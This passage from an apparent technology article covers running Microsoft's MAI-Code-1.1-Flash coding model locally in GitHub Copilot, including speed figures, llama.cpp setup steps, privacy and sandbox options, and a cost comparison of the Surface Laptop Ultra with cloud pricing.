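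The nine-call session used earlier would take about eight minutes, excluding the time to run tools. The model would spend about a minute and a half reading 80,000 tokens of new input and six and a half minutes writing 20,000 tokens. A typical Copilot call, with 5,000 new input tokens and 247 output tokens, would take about 10 seconds plus any time for reasoning. The median call to a cloud model takes 5.3 seconds.

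A smaller model runs faster on the same hardware. *Qwen3-Coder 30B on a Surface Laptop Ultra* (Wiggers, 2026) reports 90.9 tokens per second for short replies from a coding model with 30 billion parameters. Developers who mostly ask for small edits may prefer such a model, which also leaves more memory for other programs.

### Setting it up in Copilot

Microsoft promised experimental support in the Copilot app, the command-line tool and Visual Studio Code by the end of October. The following steps for the app come mostly from mniehaus, who needed three hours to get his hardware ready.

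1. **Use Windows 11.** mniehaus reached the last step on Windows Server 2025 before he found that it lacks the necessary support.
2. **Install the Copilot app and llama.cpp.** Winget, the Windows tool for installing software, has both. El Bruno also had to update the Microsoft Visual C++ runtime.
3. **Add the CUDA files for an NVIDIA graphics card.** The Winget version of llama.cpp doesn't include them. They must match both the llama.cpp version and the processor, which is ARM64 for RTX Spark and x64 for most other PCs.
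4. **Tell the app where llama.cpp is.** Set the environment variable `LLAMACPP_SERVER_PATH` to the full path of `llama-server.exe`. Running that program with `--list-devices` shows whether it has found the graphics card.
5. **Add the provider.** In the app's settings, open "Model providers", click "Add provider" and choose "Windows ML". Then download the model.
6. **Set the context size and start the model.** If memory is short, reduce the context and set "Parallel slots" to 1, so that the model handles one request at a time.

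The command-line tool can use any local server that offers an OpenAI-compatible connection, according to GitHub's *Copilot CLI now supports BYOK and local models* (2026). The llama.cpp server offers one, so the same setup should also work on a Mac or Linux computer with enough memory, provided llama.cpp supports the model there.

A Copilot subscription may not be necessary. GitHub says people without a Copilot plan can set up their own model provider when they first open the app, although it wrote those instructions before Windows ML was an option. Brethof AI's *GitHub Copilot CLI review* reports that the command-line tool worked without a GitHub account.

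### Local, automatic and offline

Developers can select the local model themselves or let Copilot's Auto setting choose between local and cloud models. *Bringing local models and sandboxed tools to Windows and GitHub Copilot* (Nikoletich and Schaefer, 2026) presents Auto as a way to spare developers that choice. In longer sessions, Auto takes the cache into account, as it does when it chooses between cloud models. Copilot's support for local models began with RTX Spark computers.

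Switching to the cloud also sends the conversation there, including any code in it. Anyone who needs the code to stay on the machine should therefore select the local model instead of Auto.

Even then, Copilot can use the network. The model runs locally, but its output can make the harness run a command that downloads a package or uploads a file. GitHub (2026) addresses this separately with a local sandbox, which restricts the files, networks and passwords that Copilot's commands can reach. Organizations can require the sandbox.

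Brethof AI found that Copilot's command-line tool sends usage data to GitHub and updates itself by default, even when nobody is signed in. A separate offline mode stops the usage data. For confidential work, a developer needs the local model, the offline mode and a sandbox without network access. The developer can unplug the network cable during a trial session to check whether anything still depends on the internet.

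### When the laptop pays for itself

Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra costs $5,899.99 with 128 GB of memory, according to 智东西's *首款RTX Spark电脑，开卖！可跑1200亿参数大模型* (2026). That amount would buy 4.9 billion output tokens at Copilot's price of $1.20 per million. At 51.12 tokens per second, the laptop would take about three years of continuous use to generate that many.

This calculation favors the cloud because it leaves out what cloud users pay for input. The table adds those charges for the nine-call session and the typical Copilot call. Its figures assume that the laptop processes 900 tokens of new input per second.

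| Cloud use that the laptop replaces | Cloud price | Number needed to break even | Time running nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output only | $1.20 per million tokens | 4.9 billion tokens | 3.0 years |
| Nine-call sessions | 4.64 cents each | 127,000 | 1.9 years |
| Typical Copilot calls | 0.26 cents each | 2.3 million | 9 months |

The typical call shortens the time most because nearly all of its cost is for input, and half of that is for text the laptop already has in its cache. However, the estimate of nine months is too optimistic because the figures for that call leave out the model's reasoning tokens.

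A developer who runs 20 sessions a day, 250 days a year, would save $232 a year, which gives the 25 years mentioned at the start. The saving would be half that if the alternative is GPT-6 Luna, and zero if the sessions would have fit within a Copilot subscription that the developer keeps anyway.

For someone who needs a new laptop anyway, only the extra cost counts. The cheapest Surface Laptop Ultra has 24 GB of memory and costs $2,599, so the difference is about $3,300. That cuts all the payback times by 44%, to about 14 years for the developer with 20 sessions a day. Electricity adds little. If the laptop drew 100 watts, an eight-minute session would use about 0.2 cents' worth at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour.

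An agent that works around the clock comes closest to breaking even, but it would run on a machine the developer also wants to use. It may need 75.5 GB of memory, which would leave less for builds and tests.

### Other reasons to run it locally

Some organizations don't allow their code to leave their own systems, or work on networks with no internet connection. The price of the cloud version doesn't matter to them, and the useful comparison is with other models that run locally. Microsoft's results against GPT OSS 120B are encouraging, but they cover only that one older model.

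A local copy also stays the same when the models in Copilot change or disappear, so a team can keep using the version it tested and repeat its measurements.

A copy already on disk should keep working after GitHub removes the cloud version on 18 December. The Copilot app might stop offering the download, though, so it is safer to download the model before then. GitHub mentions no local version of MAI Code 2 or MAI Code 2 Flash in its release notice, so MAI-Code-1.1-Flash may remain Microsoft's newest downloadable coding model for some time.
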